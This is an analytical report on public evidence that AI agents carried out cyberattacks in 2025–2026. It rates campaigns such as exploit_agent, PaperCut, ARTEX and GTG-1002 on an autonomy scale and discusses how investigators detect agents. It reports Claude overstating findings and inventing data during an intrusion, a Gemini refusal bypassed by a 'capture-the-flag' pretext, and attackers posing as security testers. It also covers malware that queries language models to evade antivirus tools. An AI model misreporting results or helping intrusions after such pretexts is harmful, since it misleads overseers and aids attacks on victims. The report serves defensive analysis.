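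The system is rated Level 5 because it looks for flaws by comparing code, writes exploits for them, and runs those exploits without waiting for approval. Together, these actions cover more than one stage of the attack lifecycle, as the published wording for Level 5 requires. The stolen data makes it more likely that the system was in use, but it isn't evidence of autonomy. The rating would be the same without the Russian comments and the later-stage scripts.

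GTIG's analysts are good at reading code, and if they read this code correctly, exploit_agent was almost certainly built to work at Level 5. It probably also completed a Level 5 attack on a real organisation, but this is less certain. Outsiders have GTIG's judgement, Vanderlee's description and the victims' data, but no published run that connects them. If Level 5 also required AI to move through a victim's network and take the data, the public evidence would not be enough to show that exploit_agent had reached it.

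The configuration file supports the judgement about design particularly well. Its comment refers to keys for "auto-exploitation", so somebody named unattended attack as a feature and expected a user to switch it on. Investigators would struggle to get such evidence of intent from a victim's machine, where a fast sequence of requests might come from an agent, an ordinary script or several people working at once. But naming the feature separately suggests that the system could also run without it, and the mention of a "chat" suggests that a user could talk to some part of the system and perhaps direct it. The press accounts do not indicate how often the operator did so.

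### What one server cannot show

It is almost impossible to estimate how many such systems exist from a single exposed server, because nobody knows what proportion of operators leave a server open by mistake. If researchers found every open server, one discovery would suggest about a hundred operators if one in a hundred made this mistake, but only about two if half did. Researchers surely miss some open servers as well.

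The attackers whom researchers catch this way are also unlikely to be typical. They made a basic security error, so more careful attackers, including most of those who work for governments, will be underrepresented. The careful attackers' systems might be more or less autonomous than exploit_agent. If attackers who hand most of their work to AI are the most likely to leave a server exposed, evidence from exposed servers could overstate how autonomous attacks usually are.

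Twelve days before Google's announcement, the security company Acronis reported an attack system broadly similar to Exploit_agent. Its investigation, *BOSSAI*, describes a single operator who used a network of 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Two discoveries in the same month make it harder to treat either as an isolated case, but they do not show how common such systems are, because each company reported a case it considered remarkable.

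It is unclear how many people used exploit_agent. Information Age wrote of comments in "an installation" of it on one server, so there may be others. Because the system is software, a second attacker would need only the files, some access keys and a machine to run it on. Google's analysts rely on this in their forecast. They think it "highly likely" that threat actors will keep using such frameworks, citing the low barrier to entry, the ease of adding new exploits and the potential to attack on a massive scale. An analyst can judge the first two from the files on one server, but the third also depends on how often the exploits work.

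## Evidence from live intrusions and network traffic

An intrusion leaves records on the victim's machines and network even when the attacker's server stays hidden. In 2026, investigators used such records, sometimes together with the attackers' files, to study several campaigns in which AI agents took part. The news coverage does not give Google's level for any of these campaigns, so their ratings here are estimates based on the published wording of Level 5.

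### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is a program that schools, libraries and companies run on their own servers to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026, an education customer reported a break-in to the Australian company that makes it. The company's chief executive wrote in PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026) that the customer's logs pointed to a flaw the company had not known about. The first attackers were therefore using a zero-day. PaperCut released an emergency patch within 17 hours. The chief executive wrote that the company knew nothing about the hackers, which leaves open whether they used AI.

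The patch gave other attackers a starting point. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, an attacker whom the security company GreyNoise describes as probably Russian-speaking set up an empty workspace on a machine that GreyNoise had been tracking since July. The attacker downloaded copies of PaperCut from before and after the fix, then used AI to compare them, write exploits and test those exploits, partly in a private lab that imitated an organisation's network. At 18:39, less than four hours after starting, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia. By 21:00 the attacker had domain administrator access, which gives control over almost every computer on a network.

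The full campaign began at 08:30 the next morning. It reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September it had compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries, nearly half of them in education, where PaperCut has many customers.

The later stages succeeded much less often. According to GreyNoise, the attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers and more sensitive system secrets from 147, but became domain administrator at only 12 victims. At those 12, the attacker copied the organisation's whole credential database. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass the access to someone else.

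The best evidence of AI's role came from the attacker's systems. Investigators at Blackpoint Cyber, a company that monitors clients' networks, traced an attack on a PaperCut server back to the same machine and found an open directory there. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes running notes in which an AI assistant recorded what it had finished, what had gone wrong and what to try next. GreyNoise's timeline records the attacker adding eight invented users to a private lab. No network sensor could have seen that, so GreyNoise must have had similar access.

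These records also show human involvement. The assistant described material as "requested by user" in one note and a long scan as "interrupted by user" in another. In GreyNoise's timeline, the software asked for permission to continue at 16:04 on the first day, and the next step came less than five minutes later. At some victims, the attacker did nothing for days between the break-in and the next stage.

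The permission request matters most for a rating because it shows that the software could not always proceed alone. There may have been other requests, since GreyNoise's timeline lists only 25 events over four days. GreyNoise's researchers judged, in a statement quoted in SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint more cautiously wrote that the campaign was "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation".

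The two companies also describe the attack software differently. GreyNoise described hundreds of AI agents running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's scaffolding for coding agents. Blackpoint found that conventional programs with fixed rules filtered targets, attacked up to 200 servers at once and retried failures. In its account, AI supported those programs through tasks such as finding out why a run had failed and changing the code. If the same was true of the launch, the 26-second burst shows how fast an ordinary program can run when AI has helped write it. The hundreds of remote sessions that GreyNoise recorded at the launch could have come from many agents or from one program opening many connections.

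Blackpoint's files contain examples of the repair work. A summary dated 1 September sorted 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the expected output never appeared, and in 60 the exploit worked but the attempt to create an administrator account failed. Another note recorded that the project's test for success was wrong because it counted connections as open before they existed. The next version required proof of a real connection. A fixed script could not have corrected its own test, but the operator may have noticed the mistake and told the assistant to fix it.

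GreyNoise also saw signs of agents straying from their instructions. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and Ukraine, yet 20 of the 440 compromised servers were in eight of those countries. Ordinary filtering problems could also explain this. The attacker used a free database to match addresses to countries, and such databases contain errors. Blackpoint also found a later instruction to keep four countries out of new lists, including Brazil and South Africa, which account for 14 of the 20 servers. This suggests that the filtering had been incomplete until then.

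PaperCut's account neither confirms nor contradicts the AI findings. PaperCut's *URGENT Security Advisory* (2026) says that the company has not verified GreyNoise's technical indicators and that the indicators did not come from customers' reports. It also lists commands that an intruder ran on a compromised server, most of them one to ten minutes apart, which is about the pace of a person reading each result before typing the next command. The list appears among indicators dated 30 August, the day before the campaign GreyNoise described began, so it probably comes from the first wave of attacks. PaperCut wrote that intruders' behaviour in the second wave was "more sophisticated", which could mean AI agents or better hackers.

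Under Mancini's wording, the campaign was Level 5 because AI carried out several stages and at least one operator was involved. It also went further into victims' networks than exploit_agent is publicly known to have gone. But if human approval rules out Level 5, the permission request puts the campaign at a lower level.

Google's claim in November suggests that GTIG does apply such a condition. Google described attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a human in the loop "for the first time". Eleven weeks earlier, however, the PaperCut attacker had gone from a patch to hundreds of break-ins. GreyNoise and Blackpoint published their findings on 9 September, so GTIG almost certainly knew of the case. It may have decided that the operator was too involved, or never have rated the campaign.

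### ARTEX

Attackers have also used ready-made frameworks. ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework, appeared on GitHub in July 2026. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user describes a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands with little further human involvement. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. In the installations researchers examined, attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper models, which showed no sign of refusing requests presented as penetration testing.

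Since at least August, attackers have used ARTEX against banks, government bodies, hospitals, defence companies and others. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states use it. In South Korea, attackers stole about 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

Another campaign hit customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a data-backup service. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate accounts of organisations further down the supply chain. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced the text six days later with "attempted sign-ins" instead. The FBI had apparently corrected the alert. This is a large change, because an attempted sign-in may have failed.

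The FBI sorted the observed activity by stage of attack. AI agents worked out what stolen cloud credentials would let them do, exploited flaws in websites and installed web shells. Inside one network, they catalogued more than 110,000 entries in the directory of users and machines. Security software blocked them when they tried to reach the servers that control a network. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

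The FBI's list covers nearly the whole attack lifecycle, but it combines many incidents. Each level on the scale applies to a single attack, and the list would look the same if agents had carried out a different stage at each victim. To rate one ARTEX intrusion, an analyst needs that victim's records.

The operator's role is also uncertain. People still pick the targets and supervise the runs, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press reporting on the FBI's warnings. "Supervise" could mean approving each step or occasionally checking a screen. In October, Google called the intrusions "highly-automated", which doesn't rule out human involvement either. The most automated intrusions probably meet the published wording of Level 5, but others may not.

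The number of ARTEX installations is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because security researchers and authorised testers run some of them. The FBI cited researchers who had found more than 1,600 control panels open to the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup relayed a later count of 8,427 between June and late November, most of them first seen after the developer had removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October. The security company CrowdStrike provided more direct evidence by linking ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations by a group it calls Vapor Panda.

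### CAIRN and PentAGI

Google also found two other open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, in activity against an aerospace organisation in the United States and organisations across Asia. The order in which Otto lists the tools and targets suggests that attackers used CAIRN against the aerospace organisation and PentAGI in Asia, but the sentence could also mean that they used both tools in both places.

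*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that frameworks of this type can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics according to the target's responses. Those are general abilities, and at the aerospace organisation the agents may have got in and explored the network, or they may have scanned a website and found nothing. Otto's word, "targeting", would cover both. A person probably chose the organisation, since aerospace companies are common targets for espionage, but no public evidence shows how closely anyone directed the agents. The case could therefore belong at any level up to the top one.

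If the attackers used PentAGI only for scanning, the activity in Asia falls below Level 5, however little the operator did. Level 5 requires several stages, and scanning is part of only one, reconnaissance. If PentAGI's agents also exploited what they found, the rating could be higher.

### A Chinese framework and a six-hour operation

In November, Google reported evidence that a group analysts link to China was developing its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Two months earlier, CyberInsider had described a China-linked espionage group that tried to design an agent to observe a target, reason about possible actions and carry out discovery tasks such as scanning for open services. GTIG said then that the group had not got beyond trying to build the agent. The two reports may concern the same group, in which case work on the project had continued.

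The scale cannot be applied without a known victim or attack, but the finding is still useful as evidence of intent. A spy agency has good reason not to rely on a public tool such as ARTEX, because defenders have learned to recognise its traces, and a private framework could be much harder to identify.

Google's September issue described a credential-theft operation that an attacker planned, built and launched in under six hours from a compromised cloud account. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, dated the case to the second quarter of 2026. The PaperCut attacker took almost 18 hours to go from an empty workspace to a full campaign, though that included developing an exploit.

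Cloud providers usually log what an account does and when, so investigators can often time an operation like this quite accurately. The logs record which account issued a command, but not whether a person or a model decided to issue it. AI could have planned the operation, written the code and launched it, or a skilled thief could have used AI to adapt tools they already had. GTIG had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory, so it evidently thought people had some part in this one. The case is probably below Level 5 if that level excludes human approval, but too few details are public for a firm rating.

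### How investigators recognise an agent

Blackpoint found an assistant's notes, but investigators rarely do and usually have to work from the victim's records. The FBI's notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered credentials as common signs of an agent. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.) Each of these signs can appear in ordinary server logs.

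Pace is the easiest to measure. A person needs at least a few seconds to read a reply, then choose and type the next command. If the newspaper's logs show hundreds of different requests a second apart, nobody can have considered each one. In the PaperCut campaign, 11 organisations were broken into in 26 seconds, or about one every 2.4 seconds. The operator cannot have reviewed each break-in separately, but could have approved the whole batch beforehand.

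To detect error recovery, an investigator looks at how the requests change. If the newspaper's server rejects a request because a field is missing, and the next request arrives two seconds later with the field filled in, whatever sent it probably used the error message. Logs from several victims are especially helpful because a script usually tries its alternatives in the same order everywhere, while an agent's attempts are more likely to vary with each server's replies.

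Repeated attempts are informative if they show that the intruder is learning. An intruder who tries the same exploit a hundred times could be running a simple script. An agent might try three versions of an exploit, find a password in a settings file, and use it on the database within seconds. The timing shows how long the agent took to change its plan after finding the password.

Agents also tend to be noisy, as Google noted in November. In ARTEX attacks, the FBI saw more than 500 requests sent to guess the names of web directories. A careful human intruder would avoid sending so many, because each failed guess adds a line to the victim's logs. The noise gives defenders a chance to notice the attack, but the FBI warned that the attackers' speed leaves little time to respond.

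Logs sometimes identify the tool an attacker used. ARTEX may put its name in file names or in the text that identifies a program to a website, and it may create account names within seconds. Identifying the tool can reveal more than pace does, because researchers have studied ARTEX and know which steps its agents can take by themselves. The evidence is still indirect, since users can modify open-source software or supervise it closely. The FBI also found that attackers may change the identifying text, for instance by adding "authorized" to make the traffic look like a legitimate security test.

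### Why scripts and skilled people leave similar traces

The most convincing evidence of an AI agent is a long series of well-chosen changes made faster than anyone could type. The speed rules out a person making each decision, and sensible responses to unexpected errors make a simple script unlikely. Neither sign is enough alone, because a script is at least as fast as an agent and a skilled person also responds sensibly.

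In the PaperCut campaign, a conventional program may have produced the fastest burst. GreyNoise recorded a bug that was "found and fixed automatically" during the second day, but a victim would have seen only failed requests followed later by better ones, the same pattern a programmer would have left by fixing the bug by hand. The attacker's files showed that AI worked on such repairs, which victims' logs could not have shown.

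Quick progress inside a network can also be misleading. GreyNoise reported that the attacker went from initial access to domain administrator at an American high school in seven minutes. At some victims, PaperCut ran on the server that controls the network, or under an account with full powers. There, the attacker only had to create an account and add it to the administrators' group, which a prepared script can do almost instantly. The longest time among the 12 victims was 144 minutes, which would be unremarkable for a skilled person.

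Slow traces don't rule out an agent either. The model may take a long time to answer, the attacker may add delays to avoid detection, or the agent may be waiting for approval. Any of these would produce gaps similar to the minutes between commands in PaperCut's advisory, even though those gaps look human.

Investigators also have to consider how common scripts are. Suppose the newspaper's website receives 1,000 automated attacks in a month, 50 from agents and 950 from scripts. Suppose also that nine in ten agents and three in ten scripts change a failed request within seconds. The newspaper would see this behaviour in 45 attacks by agents and 285 by scripts, so the chance that such an attack involved an agent would be only 14%.

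If the changes also closely fit the error messages in 80% of those 45 agent attacks, but in only 2% of the script attacks, the newspaper is left with 36 agent attacks and about six script attacks, so the chance that an agent was responsible is now about 86%. These figures are invented, but they show why a fast retry is weak evidence alone and much stronger when each change fits the error message.

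Even if investigators were certain that an agent was present, they would still need evidence of who made the decisions. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from a security centre at the University of Texas, describes an August 2026 case in which researchers recovered that evidence in a complete session log. After a single human prompt, an agent looked for targets running one product and concluded that it probably could not break into any of them. It then compared ten product families by how widely organisations used them, and picked a new one to attack. Ordinary good configuration by the intended victims stopped the campaign.

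Someone watching the network would have seen probes of one product and then another, but a person changing their mind would have produced the same traffic. The researchers could attribute the change of target to the agent because they had the log.

Evidence from victims is generally much better for establishing which stages an attack reached than how much a person was involved. A web shell in the website's files shows that the intruder got in, a new administrator account shows that they gained more control, and a large outgoing transfer suggests that they took data. These traces do not show whether a person approved each step beforehand.

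The table therefore gives a range, or leaves the level blank, where there is not enough public evidence to assign a single level. An asterisk marks an estimate made by the author, not Google.

| Campaign | Stages done by AI | Known human role | Level | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploit_agent | Finding flaws, writing and running exploits | Supplied access keys; probably chose targets | 5 (Google's, by inference) | High for its design, lower for a completed attack |
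| PaperCut | Exploit development to credential theft, with help from scripts | Made requests, interrupted a scan, received a permission request | 5\*, or below 5\* if approval rules it out | High for the stages, medium for the level |
| ARTEX | Reconnaissance to data theft, across many incidents | Set goals; may have supervised | Up to 5\*, depending on the incident | Medium |
| CAIRN, US aerospace | Unknown | Unknown; probably chose the target | Up to 5\* | Low |
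| PentAGI, Asia | Scanning | Unknown | Below 5\* if only scanning | Low |
| China-nexus framework | None known | Building the framework | No attack to rate\* | High |
| Six-hour credential theft | Unclear; possibly planning, building and launch | Unclear | Up to 5\*, probably lower | Low |

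## Evidence from AI companies' logs and malware samples

A victim's records seldom show whether a person approved a step in the attack. The company that runs the attacker's AI model is better able to tell, because its systems handle every request to the model.

### What a provider can see

Suppose the newspaper's intruder uses an agent built on a commercial model. The newspaper has a record of a failed request followed by a better one, while the model provider's logs contain the goal the intruder set, the error message the agent passed to the model, and the corrected code the model returned. The provider can also estimate how often the intruder stepped in, because scaffolding usually returns a tool's output in a fixed format, whereas a person's message tends to follow a pause and contain something new, such as a change of target.

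In an AI company's logs, as in a victim's records, speed alone does not show that a model is choosing its own steps. In May 2026, Google described a North Korean group, APT45, that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. A short script can send such prompts by working through a list of flaws, with the model answering one question at a time.

Attackers sometimes unintentionally reveal details of their operations when they ask an AI model for help. In November 2025, Google described an Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, that posed as a student and asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the campaign.

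The purpose of a request can be harder to establish. A China-linked actor asked Gemini to identify flaws on a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legal hacking competition, and Gemini gave useful answers. Google pointed out that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

### What a provider misses

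A provider has no record of work that an attacker does with another company's model or on their own machine. If the newspaper's intruder sends no requests for six hours, they may be asleep, working by hand, or using a model that is less likely to refuse. The provider cannot tell which, so it could overestimate or underestimate AI's share of the attack.

AI companies may also struggle to link the requests they do receive to a single attacker. In its May issue, Google described services that give attackers anonymous access to paid models and automatically register new accounts, so one campaign's requests can look like they come from many small customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who instead used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key initially appear to come from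 its rightful owner.

The provider also depends on the attacker's software for information about the victim. If an agent reports that it has copied the subscriber list, the log contains the claim, but the file may be empty. To confirm a break-in, the provider needs evidence from the victim. The log may also lack a record of human approvals, because an intruder can click "yes" in their own control panel and the only trace may be a delay before the next request.

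### Gemini as an adviser

Google's earlier cases are examples of less autonomous AI use. Google described them before the November 2026 issue, and the news coverage of that issue doesn't include levels for them. The author added the ratings here later.

Most of the attackers used Gemini for ordinary office tasks such as research, writing and fixing code. In February 2026, Google described examples from the last quarter of 2025. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to reply. The North Korean group UNC2970, which impersonates recruiters, looked up technical jobs and salaries at defence companies. A Chinese actor, UNC795, used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions, though Gemini refused to help it build tools that broke Google's rules.

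These cases fall below Level 5 because people decided what to do with the AI's answers and carried out the attacks. This is true even of UNC795, which used AI throughout the attack lifecycle. Google wrote in the same issue that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI.

APT31, another Chinese group, came closer to delegating work to AI. It told Gemini to act as a security expert, tried the agent tool Hexstrike, and had the model analyse test results and write testing plans against specific American targets. This automated some of the preparation, but Google did not report that the model had broken into any systems.

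### Malware that calls a model

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs on a victim's machine. Its code shows which decisions the author left to the model, so a sample can be good evidence of autonomy even when no provider has a log. But a sample does not show whether anyone used the malware successfully.

Google identified PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025 and described it that November. The malware was designed to get new versions of its own code from Gemini so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. One variant was designed to do this every hour. The developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the code. Google judged that the experimental malware could not yet compromise a device, so there is no attack to rate on the five-level scale.

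In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was using the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. The malware was disguised as an image generator and used Qwen, a Chinese model hosted by Hugging Face, to generate commands for collecting system information and copying documents. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation.

A sensible rating for PROMPTSTEAL is below Level 5, the highest level, though the malware would qualify for it on a loose reading of the published definition. The malware's author had already decided what it would collect and in what order, and the model only translated those instructions into commands. The loose reading would count the commands for exploring the computer and for collecting files as two stages, and nobody approved those commands before they ran.

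HONESTCUE leaves even less to the model. Google found samples in September 2025 and published its analysis in February 2026. The malware asks Gemini for code that downloads and runs a second malicious program, then runs whatever code Gemini returns. Google thinks the developer was one person or a small group, probably still testing the idea. The prompt looks harmless on its own, so Google could easily have missed its purpose without the malware samples.

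PROMPTSPY is Android malware that lets a model choose actions on the infected phone. The security company ESET first identified it, and Google published a further analysis in May 2026. The malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its position on the screen, and the malware carries out the action. Because the model responds to what is on the screen, this can work on phones with different menus, where a fixed list of taps would fail.

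The only known use of this ability was to keep the malicious app pinned in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would stay active. PROMPTSPY can also record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and block attempts to uninstall it, but Google did not attribute those functions to the model's decisions. Because the goal is separate from the fixed part of the prompt, Google thinks the malware's author meant the model to do other tasks too. The demonstrated use covers only one stage of an attack, keeping access, so it falls below Level 5.

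In May, Google had already described such malware running commands "devoid of human supervision", but it did not announce until November that attacks had reached the top of its scale. GTIG therefore probably requires more for Level 5 than a model acting without supervision. This fits the condition that AI carry out several stages of an attack.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

The May issue also described a zero-day exploit that GTIG believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second check, such as a code sent to a phone) in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password. They planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have stopped them before they began.

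GTIG did not think the attackers had used Gemini, so it had no log to consult. It had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, based largely on the code. The script had long explanatory notes, detailed help menus and a textbook style. It also gave the flaw an official-looking severity score that a model had apparently made up. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) similarly described the evidence as features common in AI-generated code.

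These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. Google also argued that the flaw was of a kind that language models are well suited to finding. The program's developer had written an exception that contradicted the two-factor rule. Conventional scanners look mainly for crashes and unsafe handling of data, while a model can work out what the code is meant to do and notice the contradiction. A careful human reviewer can do this too, so the argument makes AI discovery plausible but doesn't prove it.

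The case falls below Level 5 because the evidence covers only preparation and does not show how closely a person directed it. In September, Google had not seen attackers use fully autonomous systems to exploit zero-days against real targets, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The November finding did not change that, because exploit_agent attacks n-days.

| Case | Date | What the model did | Level (author's estimate) |
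|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini used for research, phishing and code | Late 2025 | Gave advice and wrote drafts | Below 5 |
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | Was meant to rewrite the malware | No attack to rate |
| PROMPTSTEAL | June 2025 | Wrote commands to a fixed plan | Below 5 |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Wrote code to fetch another program | Below 5 by design |
| PROMPTSPY | Analysed May 2026 | Chose taps and swipes | Below 5 in its known use |
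| Zero-day exploit | May 2026 | Wrote the exploit and may have found the flaw | Below 5 |

### Anthropic's November 2025 espionage campaign

The campaign Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 was far more autonomous. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins.

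The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration-testing tools. Their framework divided each intrusion into small technical tasks for several Claude agents, tracked progress and passed results between stages. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences.

People still made decisions at several points. This table combines Anthropic's original account with later details from Guru and colleagues.

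| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped systems and looked for weaknesses | Started the work |
| Exploitation | Found flaws, then wrote, tested and launched exploits | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and keys and tried them on other systems | Authorised the use of stolen credentials |
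| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted what it found | Approved what to take and directed the final download |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole operation | Used the records to plan further work |

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based Claude's share on the number and pace of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not publish a formula. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic wrote that this pace "proves" the use of an autonomous model. The pace rules out a person typing each request, but APT45's repetitive prompts show that a script can also send requests quickly. Better evidence of autonomy is that Claude chose what to examine next and changed its approach when it met unfamiliar systems, as Guru and colleagues later described.

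Anthropic also noted that Claude read much more data than it wrote, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. This is weaker evidence, because someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a thousand documents in one page produces the same imbalance.

In one example in Anthropic's report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If both times were at the low end of their ranges, or both at the high end, the operator accounted for about 3 to 5% of the total time. The estimate of 10 to 20% must therefore include other work, such as setting up the campaign, or measure something other than time.

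Neither figure measures independence, because an agent could do 99% of the work and still need a person's approval to break in. The operator's few minutes included the decision to attack, and by Anthropic's account the exploit would not have gone ahead without it.

Claude's mistakes gave the operators another reason to check its work. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The mistakes also make the log harder to use as evidence, because it contains the same false claims of success that misled the attackers.

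Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared. Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own records. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned whether attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else did. Attacks in 2026, especially the PaperCut campaign, have made Tentler's objection much weaker. Beaumont's still applies because Anthropic named no victims and published no logs, so outsiders cannot check its estimate. Anthropic also used the report to argue that defenders need models like Claude, but it admitted that attackers had misused its product and described failures that made the attack less impressive.

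### Was the top level new in November 2026?

Like the PaperCut campaign, GTG-1002's campaign fits Mancini's wording for Level 5, but it ranks lower if human approval rules out that level. This rating is again the author's, with high confidence about the approvals but only moderate confidence about the level.

The earlier GTG-1002 campaign doesn't contradict Google's narrower claim, which Otto quotes. That claim covers only finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement, and in GTG-1002 a person approved the move from finding flaws to exploiting them. However, the campaign was broader. Claude then moved through victims' networks and sorted stolen data, which nobody has publicly shown exploit_agent doing.

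This makes it hard to treat November 2026 as the date when AI first carried out most of an attack. The change Google found was the removal of an approval step that had taken GTG-1002's operators a few minutes. Removing that step can matter a great deal to an attacker with thousands of targets, but it is a smaller change than "the first AI cyberattack" suggests.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. One Russian espionage actor's agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products did not recognise it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than 2,100 sets of cloud access tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These tokens let their holder into an account without a password.

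CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes Chinese-speaking operators, some of them undergraduates, who had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The search was highly automated, but finding flaws is only one part of an attack, and some of the possible zero-days may not have been real.

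Anthropic wrote that people "remained in the loop" in these operations by setting targets and reviewing the data that agents took out, which is a broader use of the phrase than Google's. Exploit_agent's operator probably chose its targets, so a person may have been in the loop there too by Anthropic's definition. Two companies could therefore describe the same attack in opposite terms, and whether an attack counts as the first without a human in the loop depends on the definition used.

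### Mapping 832 accounts to ATT&CK

Guru and colleagues used Anthropic's logs to study 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack methods from the summaries, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups specific methods, called techniques, under the attacker's immediate aims, called tactics. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

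Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflected the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflected how much the model could contribute to the harm and what kind of access the attacker had. Coding agents and direct programming access scored highest. The last 30 depended on actual or potential damage. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools.

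The researchers added the three parts of the score, whereas many risk formulas multiply theirs. Multiplying would give a total of zero to an attacker with working malware but no known victim, because the damage part would be zero. Adding gives that attacker a score above zero, but the total measures how concerning an account is, not how likely its attacks are to succeed.

Most accounts used Claude for preparation. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, while 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap is expected, because an attacker already inside a victim's network is likely to get more points for damage.

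The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk score, accounting for only about 7% of the variation (a correlation of 0.27). The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because its agents linked the techniques together and decided what to do next.

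The study covers only attackers who used Claude, were caught by Anthropic, and whose activity was clear enough to map, so it cannot show how common autonomous attacks are. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but the researchers acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

### What a level adds to a list of techniques

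All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but the catalogue had no identifier for an agent that runs a whole attack, changes its plan as it goes, or acts without human intervention. ATT&CK describes an attacker's actions and was not designed to record who or what decided on them.

Suppose two intruders exploit the same flaw in a newspaper's website, install a web shell and copy the subscriber list. One types every command, and the other leaves an AI agent running overnight. The two attacks use the same techniques but have different autonomy levels. Defenders need to know the techniques to clean up after an attack, for example by removing the web shell, and the autonomy level to judge how quickly the same attacker could reach hundreds of other newspapers.

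Guru and colleagues propose adding categories to ATT&CK that cut across the existing ones and cover agents' decisions. Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE when the study came out in June 2026. A single new identifier for "autonomous orchestration" would help, but it would not show where in the attack a person had stepped in. Recording beside each technique whether a person or an AI system chose it, and whether anyone had to approve it, would be more informative. For GTG-1002, the entry for exploitation would then be "chosen by AI, approved by a person", and an analyst could apply either reading of Level 5 without guessing.

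The newspaper could rarely fill in those extra fields itself. It could find the web shell on its server, but any approval would be recorded in the provider's logs or on the attacker's machine.

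## Does the evidence show an inflection point?

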